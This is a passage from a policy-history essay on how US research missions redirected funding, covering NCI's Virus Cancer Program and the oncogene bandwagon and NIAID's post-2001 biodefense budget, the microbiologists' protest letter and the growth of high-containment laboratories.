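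The committee also thought the programme had lost its purpose. Its targets had become "fuzzy" since 1964 while its budget kept growing, until the programme seemed to exist to keep itself going. Officials had designed it to prevent this kind of goal displacement. But a plan with goals and stages helps only if someone is willing to stop work that misses them, and the people best placed to do that held the contracts.

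The money went to relatively few scientists. In 1972 NCI awarded only $7 million for virology outside the programme, through 100 grants. The average contract was worth about $320,000 and the average grant $70,000. The comparison is a little unfair, because some contracts paid for animals and materials that other laboratories used. But the committee heard that being outside the programme kept good scientists from getting some of those materials.

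Zinder's committee considered the amount NCI spent on viruses appropriate and thought that viruses probably caused some human cancers. But it wanted to make the money available to more scientists, mostly through grants. It recommended that NCI end every existing contract within three years and let the contractors compete with newcomers. It also recommended that people from outside NCI form the majority of each review group. It wanted to keep the supply of standard materials and the coordination between laboratories.

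Several members of the committee worked in fields that stood to gain from these changes. Their evidence about conflicts of interest is still strong, because it describes who sat on which committee and does not depend on anyone's opinion of the science. Their recommendation to switch to grants depends more on their judgement, since NCI could have replaced the reviewers and kept the contracts.

The advisory board accepted the conclusions and appointed three of its members to see that NCI acted on them. In July 1975, The Cancer Letter's *NCI Staff Recommends Moving Cooperative Groups Into DCT* listed progress on the recommendations, but also a rush of million-dollar contracts at the institute. *State planning, cancer vaccine infrastructure, and the origins of the oncogene theory* (Scheffler and Aviles, 2022) dates NCI's virus cancer programmes from 1964 to 1978, while Fujimura says the institute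 decided in 1980 to break up what was left and move the pieces into other programmes. She reports that the overhaul reduced the money for viral cancer research.

### From viruses to the cell's own genes

By then the most important result of tumour virus research was about genes and had little to do with infection. Some animal viruses carry a gene, called an oncogene, that makes an infected cell multiply without control. In 1969 Robert Huebner and George Todaro at NCI proposed that viruses had left such genes in the cells of all animals long ago, and that chemicals or radiation could switch them on.

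Michael Bishop, Harold Varmus and their colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, tested part of this idea with the virus Rous had found. They made a piece of DNA that matched the virus's oncogene and would stick to any similar sequence. In 1976 they reported that it stuck to DNA from healthy chickens and other birds. The gene had evidently long belonged to birds, and the virus had picked it up from a chicken's cell. Huebner and Todaro were right that normal cells contain genes that can cause cancer, but wrong about where those genes came from.

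Other biologists found the same genes by studying tumours that no virus had caused. Robert Weinberg's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology put DNA from such tumours into mouse cells, some of which then behaved like cancer cells. By 1982 several laboratories had shown that one of the genes responsible, from a human bladder cancer, was a slightly altered version of a normal human gene. An animal tumour virus also carried a version of this gene, so the genes virologists had found were relevant to cancer in people who had never caught a cancer virus.

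This gave molecular biologists a stake in whether the Virus Cancer Program was judged a success. They had played only a small part in cancer research before the mid-1970s, because they had no good way to study the genes of animal cells. New methods of cutting and copying DNA gave them one, and oncogenes gave them a reason to apply for cancer money. Oncogenes were also the old programme's most promising product, so they made a better argument for funding more molecular biology if the programme had been a success than if it had been a waste.

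James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA, made this argument to NCI's director, Vincent DeVita, in 1982. Watson had mocked the War on Cancer during the 1970s, but now he complained of the "unfair public misconception" that the virus programme had failed. Since most viral oncogenes seemed to have human counterparts, he said, NCI should tell people how well it had spent their money. Watson had a stake in this as director of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, which had received $1.4 million in NCI grants in 1973 and had become a leading centre for the new methods.

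DeVita took the advice. In a 1984 essay, he put the cost of the virus programme at almost $1 billion and said that the knowledge it produced would alone justify everything the government had spent on the national cancer programme since 1971. He called this knowledge a "trust fund of information".

DeVita was judging the programme by a new standard. Its planners had promised to find out whether viruses caused human cancer and to make vaccines if they did, but he credited it with valuable knowledge about genes, which they had not promised. He also attributed the whole discovery to the programme, although NIH grants supported tumour virology throughout. Scheffler makes the more modest claim that the links between these viruses and the genetics of cancer would probably have taken much longer to discover without NCI's support. The standard cells and viruses make this plausible, since even Zinder's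 committee wanted to keep them, and they later helped scientists study HIV.

### The oncogene bandwagon

Fujimura interviewed scientists, students and administrators up to 1986 to find out why so many of them took up oncogene research at once. She calls the result a bandwagon, in which people and organisations commit to one approach partly because others have done so. In her account, a theory of cancer and a set of laboratory methods spread together as a package that each group could use for its own purposes.

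Critics attacked tumour virologists because their work had done so little for patients, and oncogenes made that work more relevant to human cancer. NCI's leaders also needed something to show Congress. DeVita told Fujimura that nobody in Congress understood the term "molecular genetics", but that congressmen paid attention when he pointed at them and said they had genes that could cause cancer. Students could expect quick results and a job from oncogene research. One graduate student switched his thesis from immunology to an oncogene after his professor told him, "There's the funding, go for it."

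The methods had also become much easier to learn, which made switching easier. By 1982 laboratories could buy a manual of recipes for handling DNA and order the enzymes by post. Oncogene researchers gave away the pieces of DNA that others needed to look for the same genes. One laboratory received so many requests that a technician spent all his time filling them, until the laboratory handed the job to a national collection.

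A senior scientist who had spent years studying how radiation makes cells cancerous sent his student to a nearby laboratory to learn the new techniques. The two then asked whether radiation damaged oncogenes. He kept his subject and expertise and added a question that funders liked, so his research changed direction only slightly.

NIH counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that growth probably came from scientists and clerks learning to use the word, since 1983 was the first year in which NIH had a category for oncogenes. DeVita gave Fujimura a figure of $198 million for molecular genetics at NCI in 1984, but admitted that it included people who were "tripping on oncogenes but looking for something else". NIH's support for genetic manipulation in cancer research, a category with a longer record, rose from $16.3 million in 1977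 to $194.4 million in 1987. That suggests a large real change, although these figures also come from a keyword search.

The budget was flat, and DeVita said in 1983 that other work would have to be cut to free the money. He said NCI had already cut chemotherapy research by about 30 percent in six years because some of it was no longer needed. The shift also reached the centre at Fort Detrick in Maryland, which had been the army's germ warfare laboratory until Nixon converted it to cancer research in 1971. NCI hired a contractor to run the centre under the largest research contract that any part of NIH had ever awarded. Ten years later NCI was reorganising it around oncogenes and molecular biology.

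Fujimura's method is better at explaining why people joined than at showing whether they were right to. *Review of Joan M. Fujimura, Crafting Science* calls her later book on the same subject "bloodless" because it leaves out the patients and takes no moral position on how some research becomes a priority. Her interviews also come mainly from people in or near the field, and immunologists and chemists who lost their grants might have described the bandwagon less favorably.

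### Whether biologists captured the money

Some of Fujimura's evidence fits the view that Congress paid for a cure and biologists used the money for genetics. A scientist in an oncogene laboratory told her that he could always get a grant to sequence another gene: "It may not solve the cancer problem, but it will give some information." Another complained that young researchers avoided fundamental problems because they needed results quickly. They were choosing work that would produce papers, which didn't necessarily mean it would help patients.

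But the contract programme had been captured before its money moved to basic biology. Its reviewers and contractors were largely the same people, and many came from the established discipline of virology, where researchers were looking for viral causes of cancer.

The virologists' main hypothesis also largely failed. *A History of Cancer Research* (Lipsick, 2021) records that viruses cause some human cancers. Hepatitis B can lead to liver cancer, and papillomaviruses to cervical cancer. But scientists have not found a virus behind most cancers of the lung, breast, bowel or prostate, which killed far more Americans. The most important human cancer viruses were also mostly of a different type from those that caused leukaemia in mice. By the late 1970s, a manager who cared only about curing cancer would have had good reason to take money from the search for viruses and spend some of it on studying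 how cancer cells work.

The change was therefore partly capture and partly correction. Molecular biologists gained a large new source of money for questions that already interested them. But they also changed what they studied, which most of the chemists who joined the nanotechnology initiative did not have to do. Their questions were more relevant to human cancer than another search for mouse viruses, though nobody in 1984 could know how much more. That year, even the founder of a company that sold materials for oncogene research said there was no clear link yet between the genes and clinical use.

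### The complaint about prevention

While virologists and geneticists argued over the laboratory money, some public health officials thought laboratories got too much of the cancer money. They had complained since before 1971 that the government neglected measures already known to work, such as campaigning against smoking and removing carcinogens from workplaces. After the act, critics said NCI still favoured basic research over prevention and early detection.

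NCI's budget for 1974 supports the second half of this complaint better than the first. The institute planned to spend only $39 million on research into detection and diagnosis, and $35 million on cancer control, which meant getting known methods of prevention, detection and treatment into use. But the largest share, $195 million, was for research on treatment, more than twice the amount planned for cancer biology.

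The label "cause and prevention" is misleading for the $146 million of research it covered. More than half the budget of the division responsible for that research went to the Virus Cancer Program, which would prevent cancer only if someone found a virus and made a vaccine. Research on cancer-causing chemicals got $36 million.

Supporters of basic biology usually reply that earlier attempts to go straight for a cure failed because scientists understood too little about cancer. The National Library of Medicine gives this explanation for the chemotherapy programme's disappointing results. It is a good argument against rushing into treatments, but it does not apply to smoking, because doctors could advise people to stop without understanding the genetics of a lung cell. By 1974 doctors had known for at least a decade that cigarettes caused lung cancer, which NCI expected to kill about 75,000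 Americans that year, more than a fifth of all cancer deaths.

NCI's defenders could also say that the act helped prevention. Spending on cancer control rose from $5.5 million in 1973 to a planned $35 million in 1974, and the act paid for new centres that screened patients and for far more chemical testing. More money for NCI would not have been enough, because the institute could not regulate cigarettes. In November 1973 its advisory board passed a resolution on smoking and lung cancer and sent it to the White House, which lost or overlooked it. The following June the board called for legal limits on tar and nicotine, and this time its chairman decided to send the resolution to members of Congress himself.

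## How biodefense money paid for research NIAID already funded

NIAID's biodefense budget rose sixfold in one year, from $187 million in 2002 to $1,162 million in 2003, whereas NCI's budget took four years to nearly triple after the War on Cancer began. To spend so much more so soon, an institute has to give much of the money to people who are ready to start, and many scientists who knew how to study dangerous germs already had NIAID grants. Hundreds of microbiologists signed a letter complaining that biodefense was drawing money and people out of their field. Soon afterward, NIAID acknowledged that it had started using biodefense money to pay for some of its existing research, and told microbiologists that they had gained from this.

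### The budget before and after the attacks

In its 2005 reply to the letter, NIAID published the following figures, in millions of dollars. "Other research" includes AIDS, and the 2006 figures are estimates.

| Fiscal year | Biodefense | Other research | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 33 | 1,744 | 1,777 |
| 2001 | 42 | 1,999 | 2,041 |
| 2002 | 187 | 2,153 | 2,340 |
| 2003 | 1,162 | 2,445 | 3,607 |
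| 2004 | 1,600 | 2,542 | 4,142 |
| 2005 | 1,658 | 2,646 | 4,304 |
| 2006 | 1,664 | 2,695 | 4,359 |

Biodefense grew from 2 percent of NIAID's budget in 2000 to 39 percent in 2005. The 2003 figure of $1,162 million is lower than the roughly $1.5 billion NIAID said it received that year, mostly because it excludes $371 million for laboratories and other facilities, which Congress put in a separate NIH account for buildings. With that money included, the 2003 total was $1,533 million. In 2004 the buildings money moved into NIAID's research budget, which accounts for most of that year's apparent increase of $438 million. The actual increase was $67 million, or about 4 percent.

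From 2000 to 2005, NIAID's research outside biodefense grew by 52 percent, while NIH's whole budget outside biodefense grew by 50 percent. This is the best evidence for NIAID's claim that the biodefense money was additional, because if NIAID had taken money from its other research to pay for biodefense, that research should have grown more slowly than the rest of NIH. But the comparison would not reveal a loss that all of NIH shared. Growth in NIH's budget outside biodefense slowed from 15 percent in 2001 to 2 percent in 2005, and Congress might have been more generous if it had not been paying for biodefense as well. In California Healthline's *More Federal Research Funding Going Toward Biodefense*, Kei Koizumi, a budget analyst at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, says the new dollars "are, I guess, crowding out" other research.

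Much of the money paid for work that was clearly biodefense. NIAID's *FY 2006 Budget* describes contracts to make and test new anthrax and smallpox vaccines, a first human trial of an Ebola vaccine, and tests of more than 1,500 compounds against relatives of the smallpox virus. The argument between NIAID and the microbiologists was mainly about ordinary research project grants, which received 29 percent of the biodefense budget in 2005, or $484 million of $1,658 million. The same kind of grant received 61 percent of the money for other research.

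### Existing grants on a new account

Before 2003, NIAID paid for research on anthrax, plague and other possible weapons from its general microbiology funds. According to the agency's reply, it then began paying for many of these studies with biodefense money instead, "allowing additional grants for non-biodefense pathogens to be funded".

NIAID did not publish how much money it freed this way. Its tables suggest that the amount was small if only research on the traditional biological weapons counted as biodefense. In 2001 the institute was funding 95 biodefense project grants, worth $27 million. If the new budget took over all of them, the freed money would have paid for about 63 other grants at their average cost in 2003. The number of other grants rose by 80 in 2003, but it had risen by 156 the year before, so the freed money had no visible effect on the totals.

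The real amount may have been larger. NIAID said that biodefense funding became a separate designation only in 2003, so someone presumably classified the earlier grants afterwards. The table lists no biodefense grants in 1996 and 36 in 1997, which probably reflects a change in counting. A study of influenza or *Salmonella* could easily have counted as general microbiology in 2001 and as biodefense in 2003, because both were on the new list of priority pathogens.

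NIAID had a good argument for accepting this. It pointed out that another agency "may not have embraced" university microbiologists if the administration had given it the money. Anthony Fauci, the institute's director, told reporters that other departments would have spent the money on similar work without NIH's scientists or its usual review of grants, according to California Healthline's *Scientists Send Petition to NIH Over Concerns About Shift in Funds*. He may have been right that NIH would spend it better, but NIAID was also telling an established field that it was lucky the money had gone to an agency that would share it with them.

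### The bill for the anthrax vaccine

Money also moved from NIAID's other research to biodefense. In 2003 the White House budget office told NIAID to develop a new anthrax vaccine and buy 25 million doses. *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003) reports that the budget office had agreed to add $250 million for the purchase. Congress objected to NIH buying medicines and removed the money, but NIAID still had to pay for the vaccine, which Fauci called "an unfunded mandate".

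The bill was $233 million, which NIAID spread over two years. In the first year, half the money would come from the biodefense budget and half from AIDS and other research. In the second year, all of it would come from biodefense. If the two years' shares were equal, research outside biodefense lost about $58 million, a little over 2 percent of its 2003 budget.

NIAID raised the money by cutting six months from grants it awarded that year, so a five-year grant lasted four and a half years. AIDS researchers were furious, and two members of Congress, Henry Waxman and Jeff Bingaman, asked their colleagues to reverse the decision. The cut also affected biodefense scientists such as Alex Strongin, whose team was looking for drugs against anthrax toxin. He had asked for five years, his reviewers gave him four, and NIAID then took off another six months.

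Two years later NIAID wrote that biodefense funds "did not and will not divert resources" from other infectious disease research. The vaccine bill contradicts this, at least for 2003. The diversion was small and apparently temporary, and Fauci blamed decisions made above him. But a mission can take money from other fields even when its budget is entirely new, because politicians may assign it more work than that budget covers.

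### More than 50 organisms

From February 2002, NIAID assembled expert panels, which worked with three categories of threats. Category A contained the worst, including anthrax, smallpox, plague, botulism, tularaemia and Ebola. Category B contained germs that were generally less deadly or harder to spread, including many that contaminate food and water. Category C covered "all emerging infectious disease threats", according to the 2006 budget document.

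From the start, officials meant the programme to cover more than the six or so diseases that most people associated with bioterrorism. Fauci and other NIAID officials wrote in an article for microbiologists that the institute's research would extend beyond Category A to "a broad range of potential pathogens" (Palmore, Folkers and colleagues, 2002). By 2005 the priority list included SARS, influenza, multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, cholera, *Salmonella* and *Listeria*.

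According to a NIAID progress report, one of the panels considered the parts of the immune system that might protect people against any germ, and the panels' advice also led the institute to modify existing calls for proposals. In its budget request for 2006, NIAID presented the discovery that dying cells release uric acid, which alerts the immune system, as possible help against bioterrorism. It also expected the programme to bring insights into diabetes, arthritis and cancer. An immunologist with no interest in weapons could reasonably think that some of this money was meant for research like hers.

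NIAID reported how much its research on various germs and diseases grew between 2000 and 2004:

| Research subject | Growth |
|---|---|
| *Campylobacter* | 617% |
| *Shigella* | 560% |
| Caliciviruses, including norovirus | 307% |
| *Salmonella* | 270% |
| *Vibrio*, including cholera | 206% |
| *Listeria* | 203% |
| Hepatitis A | 140% |
| *E. coli* that cause diarrhoea | 122% |
| Tuberculosis | 105% |
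| Hepatitis B and C | 88% |
| Sexually transmitted infections other than HIV | 65% |
| Staphylococci and enterococci | 63% |
| Hospital infections and sepsis | 49% |
| *Helicobacter pylori* | 49% |
| Malaria | 40% |

The top eight subjects are all diseases spread through food or water, and NIAID attributed much of their growth to biodefense money. Tuberculosis was partly on the list. NIAID's budget outside biodefense rose by 46 percent over those four years, and most of the other subjects grew at about that rate or a little faster. NIAID gave no dollar amounts, so some of the largest percentage increases may have been in very small programmes. Still, the pattern suggests that being on the list greatly increased a subject's funding.

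These figures, unlike the budget table, also show that NIAID did more than move old *Salmonella* grants from one account to another, because total spending on *Salmonella* nearly quadrupled. Most of the growth must have paid for additional research on the germ, unless many scientists had just added the word "*Salmonella*" to their applications. Whether that research was part of the mission depends on which germs are on the list. NIAID called it biodefense, but someone who thinks of bioterrorism as anthrax and smallpox would call it research near the mission.

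There were serious reasons to include food poisoning. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by putting *Salmonella* in restaurant salad bars in Oregon, the largest bioterrorist attack in American history. A government cannot know which germ the next attacker will choose, and a treatment for a common infection is useful even if no attack comes. But Category C had no obvious limit, since almost any infection can be called a threat once it begins to spread. NIAID could use it both to respond quickly to a new disease and to describe much of its ordinary work as defence.

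### The microbiologists' protest

On 4 March 2005, *Science* published *An open letter to Elias Zerhouni* (Altman, Bassler and colleagues). Zerhouni was the director of NIH. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, organised the letter. He approached scientists who held NIH grants for research on bacteria and fungi or had helped NIH review such grants, and 758 signed. That was about two thirds of the 1,143 scientists whom NIH funded in these fields, according to *Misdirection of National Institutes of Health Research Priorities* (Ross, 2007).

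They thought the government had exaggerated one danger and neglected others. Bonnie Bassler, a microbiologist at Princeton, told the *Washington Post* that five people had died in the anthrax attacks, while malaria, cholera and other infections killed millions. The letter called the change in spending "a misdirection of NIH priorities and a crisis for NIH-supported microbiological research".

Ebright supported this by counting grants in CRISP, NIH's public database of research projects. He compared fiscal years 1996 to 2000 with the period from 2001 to January 2005. The last column below adjusts for the periods' different lengths (5 years and 4⅓ years).

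| Subject of grant | 1996–2000 | 2001–January 2005 | Change in total | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority bioweapons agents | 33 | 497 | 15 times as many | 17 times as many |
| Other microbes that cause disease | 627 | 457 | −27% | −16% |
| Model microbes | 490 | 289 | −41% | −32% |

Model microbes are those that biologists study because they are convenient, such as harmless strains of *E. coli*. For these, the correction works as follows:

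before = 490 ÷ 5 = 98 grants a year

after = 289 ÷ 4⅓ = about 67 grants a year

change = (67 − 98) ÷ 98 = about −32 percent

The letter reported falls of 27 and 41 percent, which match the raw totals, so Ebright had not corrected for the missing eight months. NIAID was right to object, but after the correction, grants on model microbes still fell by almost a third, and the increase for bioweapons agents was slightly larger.

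The signatories wanted NIH to start new programmes for basic microbiology and to review biodefense applications in the same study sections as basic ones. They also asked NIH to broaden its definition of biodefense to include "research on basic microbial science". They argued that basic research would improve biodefense, which is plausible, since vaccine designers need to know how bacteria work. But under that definition almost any microbiologist would have qualified for biodefense money without changing her research, so the mission's loudest critics were asking NIH to let their field absorb more of the biodefense budget.

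A second letter followed on 17 March, from 77 scientists in NIH's own laboratories. Miller reports in *NIH scientists criticize agency* that they also criticised NIH's priorities but avoided blaming biodefense. Zerhouni agreed to meet the organisers of both letters. More than 50 microbiologists later met at NIH to list the opportunities they thought it was missing, but Ebright told Ross in 2007 that nothing substantial had changed.

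### Problems with the protesters' count

NIAID's most important objection was that the figures for basic research came from four of the study sections that reviewed its grants in bacterial physiology. There were 21 such sections in 2000 and 30 in 2004. If nine new sections took over applications that used to go to those four, the four would approve fewer grants even if the field was growing.

NIAID published a graph showing that the total number of bacterial physiology grants from all the panels rose sharply once the biodefense money arrived. But that total included grants on biodefense germs, so the increase cannot refute Ebright's complaint that other research had shrunk. The objection shows that his sample was too small to measure the decline of a whole field, but not that there was no decline.

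NIAID also objected to using CRISP, which contained no dollar amounts and no rejected applications. Someone searching its abstracts could mistake a passing mention for the subject of a grant. For instance, there were more abstracts containing the word "plague" than grants to study the plague bacterium.

Suppose a scientist has been studying since 1998 how *E. coli* moves proteins through its outer wall. When she renews her grant in 2003, she adds a sentence saying that plague bacteria do the same. A word search might then count her grant as bioweapons research instead of basic research. If enough scientists added such sentences, the count of bioweapons grants would rise sharply and the count of basic research grants would fall, without any change in the laboratories. Ebright's figures could therefore partly reflect relabelling. Nobody knows how much of the change this explains, but it is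 hard to believe that it explains a rise from 33 grants to 497.

The two sides also defined biodefense differently. Ebright's bioweapons category covered only six microbes, including those that cause anthrax, plague and tularaemia, according to a newspaper report quoted on the blog Daily Kos. NIAID's covered more than 50, so the same *Salmonella* grant could be classed as biodefense in NIAID's tables and as ordinary research in the letter.

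### Problems with NIAID's count

NIAID answered with figures for all its research project grants, which avoided the problems of a small sample. Amounts are in millions of dollars, and the 2005 figures are estimates.

| Fiscal year | Biodefense grants | Money | Other grants | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 82 | 21 | 3,168 | 1,162 |
| 2001 | 95 | 27 | 3,242 | 1,324 |
| 2002 | 190 | 46 | 3,398 | 1,422 |
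| 2003 | 491 | 205 | 3,478 | 1,483 |
| 2004 | 741 | 477 | 3,376 | 1,565 |
| 2005 | 887 | 484 | 3,280 | 1,622 |

From 2003 to 2005 the number of grants outside biodefense fell by 198, or 6 percent, while the number in biodefense rose by 396. NIAID said the fall happened because its budget was levelling off while inflation made each grant more expensive every year, not because of cuts.

The arithmetic is correct, but inflation explains only part of the rise in the average grant's cost. Outside biodefense, the average grant cost $426,000 in 2003 and $495,000 in 2005, an increase of 16 percent, while consumer prices rose by about 6 percent. If the average cost had followed consumer prices, NIAID could have paid for almost 3,600 grants in 2005, more than it had two years earlier. Research costs tend to rise faster than other prices, and the shortened awards of 2003 may have made that year's grants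 look unusually cheap. Even so, NIAID probably chose to pay for fewer and larger grants, a decision about its ordinary research that need not have been connected to biodefense.

The table also responds slowly to change because it counts every grant NIAID was paying for, including those from earlier years. In 2004, for example, it lists 3,376 grants outside biodefense, but the institute made only 845 new ones that year. If new awards fall, the total may keep rising until the older grants run out. Ebright counted awards, so his figures could fall while NIAID's were still rising, and both could be accurate. In *Biodefense spending by the numbers*, Miller compared the two sets of data for *The Scientist* and found "certainly not a clear picture".

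Growing competition may also explain the protest. NIH received 34,710 applications for research project grants in 2003 and 43,069 in 2005, according to a NIAID newsletter. Many scientists had entered the field or expanded their laboratories while NIH's budget was doubling, and then the growth stopped. A bacteriologist who lost her grant in 2004 might have blamed the new biodefense laboratories, but her chances would have fallen without them. That year NIAID funded only a slightly larger share of biodefense applications (25.9 percent) than of other applications (23.5 percent).

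Those percentages also suggest how far scientists had moved toward biodefense, or claimed to have. To make 316 biodefense awards and 845 others at those rates, NIAID must have received about 1,200 biodefense applications and 3,600 others. About a quarter of its applications were therefore for biodefense. Three years earlier, biodefense had made up less than 3 percent of the grants it was paying for.

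### Who received the anthrax grants

The strongest evidence of redirection is the share of grant recipients who were new to the field. The Sunshine Project, which monitored biological weapons research, examined NIAID grants from 2001 to 2005 for work on six dangerous bacteria and found that 97 percent of the principal investigators were new to such research. The number of investigators funded to study anthrax had grown from 6 to 219. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reported these findings in a 2005 article that Daily Kos quotes at length. Martin Hugh-Jones, a veteran anthrax researcher, told the *Baltimore Sun* that before 2001 everyone in the field knew each other by first name.

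Substitution cannot explain this growth, because six established laboratories could not have absorbed grants for 219 investigators. Some of the newcomers may only have added an anthrax gene to a study of many bacteria. But research on dangerous strains requires secure laboratories and special training, and most of the newcomers probably changed more than their abstracts. The Sunshine Project worried about newcomers handling dangerous strains because it thought inexperienced scientists were more likely to have accidents.

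NIAID encouraged scientists to move. Agres reports in *NIH to Scientists* that, while Congress was still deciding the 2003 budget, Fauci warned them they would be "making a big mistake" if they waited to apply. NIAID's *FY 2005 Budget* offered training awards to "established investigators coming in from other fields", which would have made it easier for them to switch. In its reply to the letter, NIAID did not deny that people were leaving other subjects, but said they would still contribute to knowledge of infectious disease, and that influenza researchers had helped with SARS without weakening influenza research.

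Some scientists felt pushed toward biodefense as well as drawn to it. Science's *Has biodefense gone overboard?* describes Patricia Kiley, a young microbiologist in Wisconsin who was wondering whether to move into biodefense because money for her own subject, how bacteria sense oxygen, had become scarce. Carol Gross, who studied *E. coli* at the University of California, San Francisco, told the university's news service that she had kept her grants but many excellent scientists had not. She thought the new money was a misguided inducement to both established and younger scientists, and said that young people were finding it very difficult to enter the field.

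Directly relevant expertise did not guarantee a grant either. Ariella Rosengard at the University of Pennsylvania was one of only two researchers in the United States known to have worked on a real smallpox protein before the attacks, but NIAID turned down her application. The reviewers may have had good reasons.

### How to separate substitution from redirection

Neither side published data that could show how much of the biodefense money paid for old work and how much changed what scientists studied. Annual totals cannot do this, because a grant on plague looks the same in them whether the scientist has studied plague for twenty years or started last month. An analyst would need to follow each scientist across 2003:

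| Research before 2003 | Research afterwards, on biodefense money | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Plague | Plague | Substitution, if a general budget paid before |
| Ordinary *E. coli* | Plague | Redirection |
| Ordinary *E. coli* | The same experiments, with plague in the abstract | Relabelling |
| None, because she was still a student | Plague | A new scientist in the field |

This requires a record of each scientist's name, the organism in her experiments and the account that paid for them. Rejected applications would also help, by showing who tried to change subjects and who could no longer get money for an old one. Lentzos (2016), in *The American biodefense industry*, used a nearly sufficient source, the RAND Corporation's database of federal awards, to sort biodefense grants and contracts from 1995 to 2005 by type of recipient, agency, amount and disease. She wanted to know whether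 the spending had created a self-sustaining industry, and concluded that it had not. The same records could show whether a laboratory changed diseases, but an analyst would also need to know which budget had paid for its earlier work.

Substitution and redirection can easily happen together. For example, an institute might fund 10 grants on plague and 90 on ordinary bacteria, then receive biodefense money for 50 plague grants. If it uses some of that money to take over the 10 existing plague grants, its general budget can fund 10 more grants on ordinary bacteria, for a total of 100. The other 40 plague grants could go to new projects, 25 of them led by scientists who give up their grants on ordinary bacteria and 15 by people from outside the institute.

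At this institute, research on ordinary bacteria has grown from 90 grants to 100, but the field has lost 25 of its 90 experienced grant holders and new people have had to replace them. An official could truthfully cite the growth, and a critic the loss. Substitution gave the field more money, while redirection took away some of its scientists. NIAID had the applications and accounts needed to find out how closely its own programme resembled this example, but its reply to the microbiologists gave only totals.

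## How biodefense spending widened and lasted after 2005

NIAID's biodefense budget levelled off at about $1.66 billion in 2005 and 2006. Funding continued even though there was no second anthrax attack. In February 2026 about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget still went to biodefense and emerging infectious diseases, according to *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*, a *Nature* investigation reprinted in *Scientific American*. That is roughly $2.2 billion, more than in 2005 in nominal dollars but less after inflation. The programme lasted partly because the buildings it had paid for needed money every year, and partly because it had expanded to cover more hazards.

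### Laboratories built for the emergency

American laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels. Level 3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when people breathe them in, such as the tuberculosis bacterium. Level 4 is for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola, and scientists there usually wear sealed suits with their own air supply. Laboratories at levels 3 and 4 are called high-containment laboratories.

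According to NIH, a panel of experts told NIAID in February 2002 that a shortage of high-containment space was a significant obstacle to developing countermeasures. NIAID responded in September 2003 with grants for two National Biocontainment Laboratories, to work at up to biosafety level 4, and nine smaller Regional Biocontainment Laboratories, to work at up to level 3. The national laboratories, at Boston University and the University of Texas Medical Branch in Galveston, received about $120 million each. Choi reports in *Biocontainment labs awarded* that the regional laboratories received $7 million to $21 million each and that the grants totaled more than $380 million.

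NIAID later awarded about $87 million for four more level 3 laboratories, according to Infection Control Today's *Large Tularemia Vaccine Contracts Among New NIAID Biodefense Awards*. That brings the construction grants to at least $467 million, which covered only part of the cost. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biocontainment Laboratories* reports thirteen regional laboratories, but NIH's later notices report twelve, so one award apparently did not lead to a working laboratory.

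NIAID also created a network of Regional Centers of Excellence for Biodefense and Emerging Infectious Diseases Research, each leading a group of research institutions. The last two centres, at the University of California, Irvine, and Colorado State University, were to receive about $10 million a year each for four years, according to Infection Control Today's *New NIAID Grants Strengthen National Biodefense and Emerging Infectious Diseases Research Network*. Two years of funding for one of these centres would therefore be about as much as the cost of the most expensive of the first nine regional laboratories.

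From the first grants, officials said the laboratories would serve more than biodefense. In the press release announcing those grants (NIAID 2003), the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said the laboratories would help against both bioterror agents and natural infections such as SARS and West Nile virus. On a later page, *Extramural Construction of Biosafety Laboratories*, NIAID offered them to university, company and government scientists studying either kind of threat, and promised that they would help local health officials in an emergency.

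### The cost of keeping them open

High-containment laboratories are expensive even when no experiments are running, because someone has to maintain the air filters, secure the pathogens, renew the certificates and keep the staff trained. New uses can then justify the continued spending, just as lessons for schoolchildren can justify heating a swimming pool that a town built for a championship.

NIAID had told universities from the start that they could compete for money to run the national laboratories. According to NIH, NIAID awarded the first operating grants in 2006, during construction, and more in 2011, and then invited applications for another round. It also funded the regional laboratories. In 2021 it opened a limited competition to upgrade their buildings, and Duke University won $3.3 million, according to NIH's *Regional Biocontainment Laboratories Facility and Building System Upgrades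 Support* (2021). In 2024 Duke received another $2.8 million for staff and equipment as part of a five-year grant, according to NIH's *Resources and Workforce Development for the Regional Biocontainment Laboratories* (2024). If NIAID pays the same amount every year, that grant will cost about $14 million, as much as NIAID spent to build some of the regional laboratories.

Some of this spending was sensible. Nobody can build a level 4 laboratory in the first month of an epidemic, and scientists need long training before they can work in one safely, so these laboratories can be worth their cost even in years without an epidemic. But the federal government did not know how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

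GAO raised this problem repeatedly. For *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), its auditors asked 12 federal agencies whether they tracked the total number of these laboratories. Some agencies knew how many worked with "select agents", the germs and toxins that the government lists as especially dangerous, but that count could miss laboratories that worked only with other germs. *The Scientist* quoted GAO's finding that "no single regulatory agency" was responsible for biosafety in all of the country's high-containment laboratories. In Britain, a central body had to approve each new high-containment laboratory.

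GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009) called for a national strategy for these laboratories. According to a later GAO report, their expansion had begun in the 1990s and accelerated after the anthrax attack, but each department had considered only the laboratories it needed for its own mission. Little had changed five years later. A July 2014 report, summarised in Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*, found that growth in the number of laboratories had depended on agencies' separate missions and the money Congress made available.

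GAO was criticising the whole government, and NIAID knew which laboratories it had paid for. But without a national count, NIAID could not show that its laboratories filled a gap left by other agencies, states and companies. The 2002 panel had found a shortage of laboratories, but nobody was responsible for announcing when it ended.

### A longer list of hazards

Congress also widened the mission. The Project BioShield Act of 2004 was meant to improve countermeasures against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 covered health emergencies "whether deliberate, accidental, or natural" and led to a new agency, the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), whose mission included pandemic influenza and emerging infections. BARDA added antibiotic resistance in 2010 and awarded $959 million for new antibiotics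 over the following decade, according to *Landscape of Push Funding in Antibiotic Research*. Those drugs might treat plague after an attack, but hospitals would also need them every day for ordinary infections.

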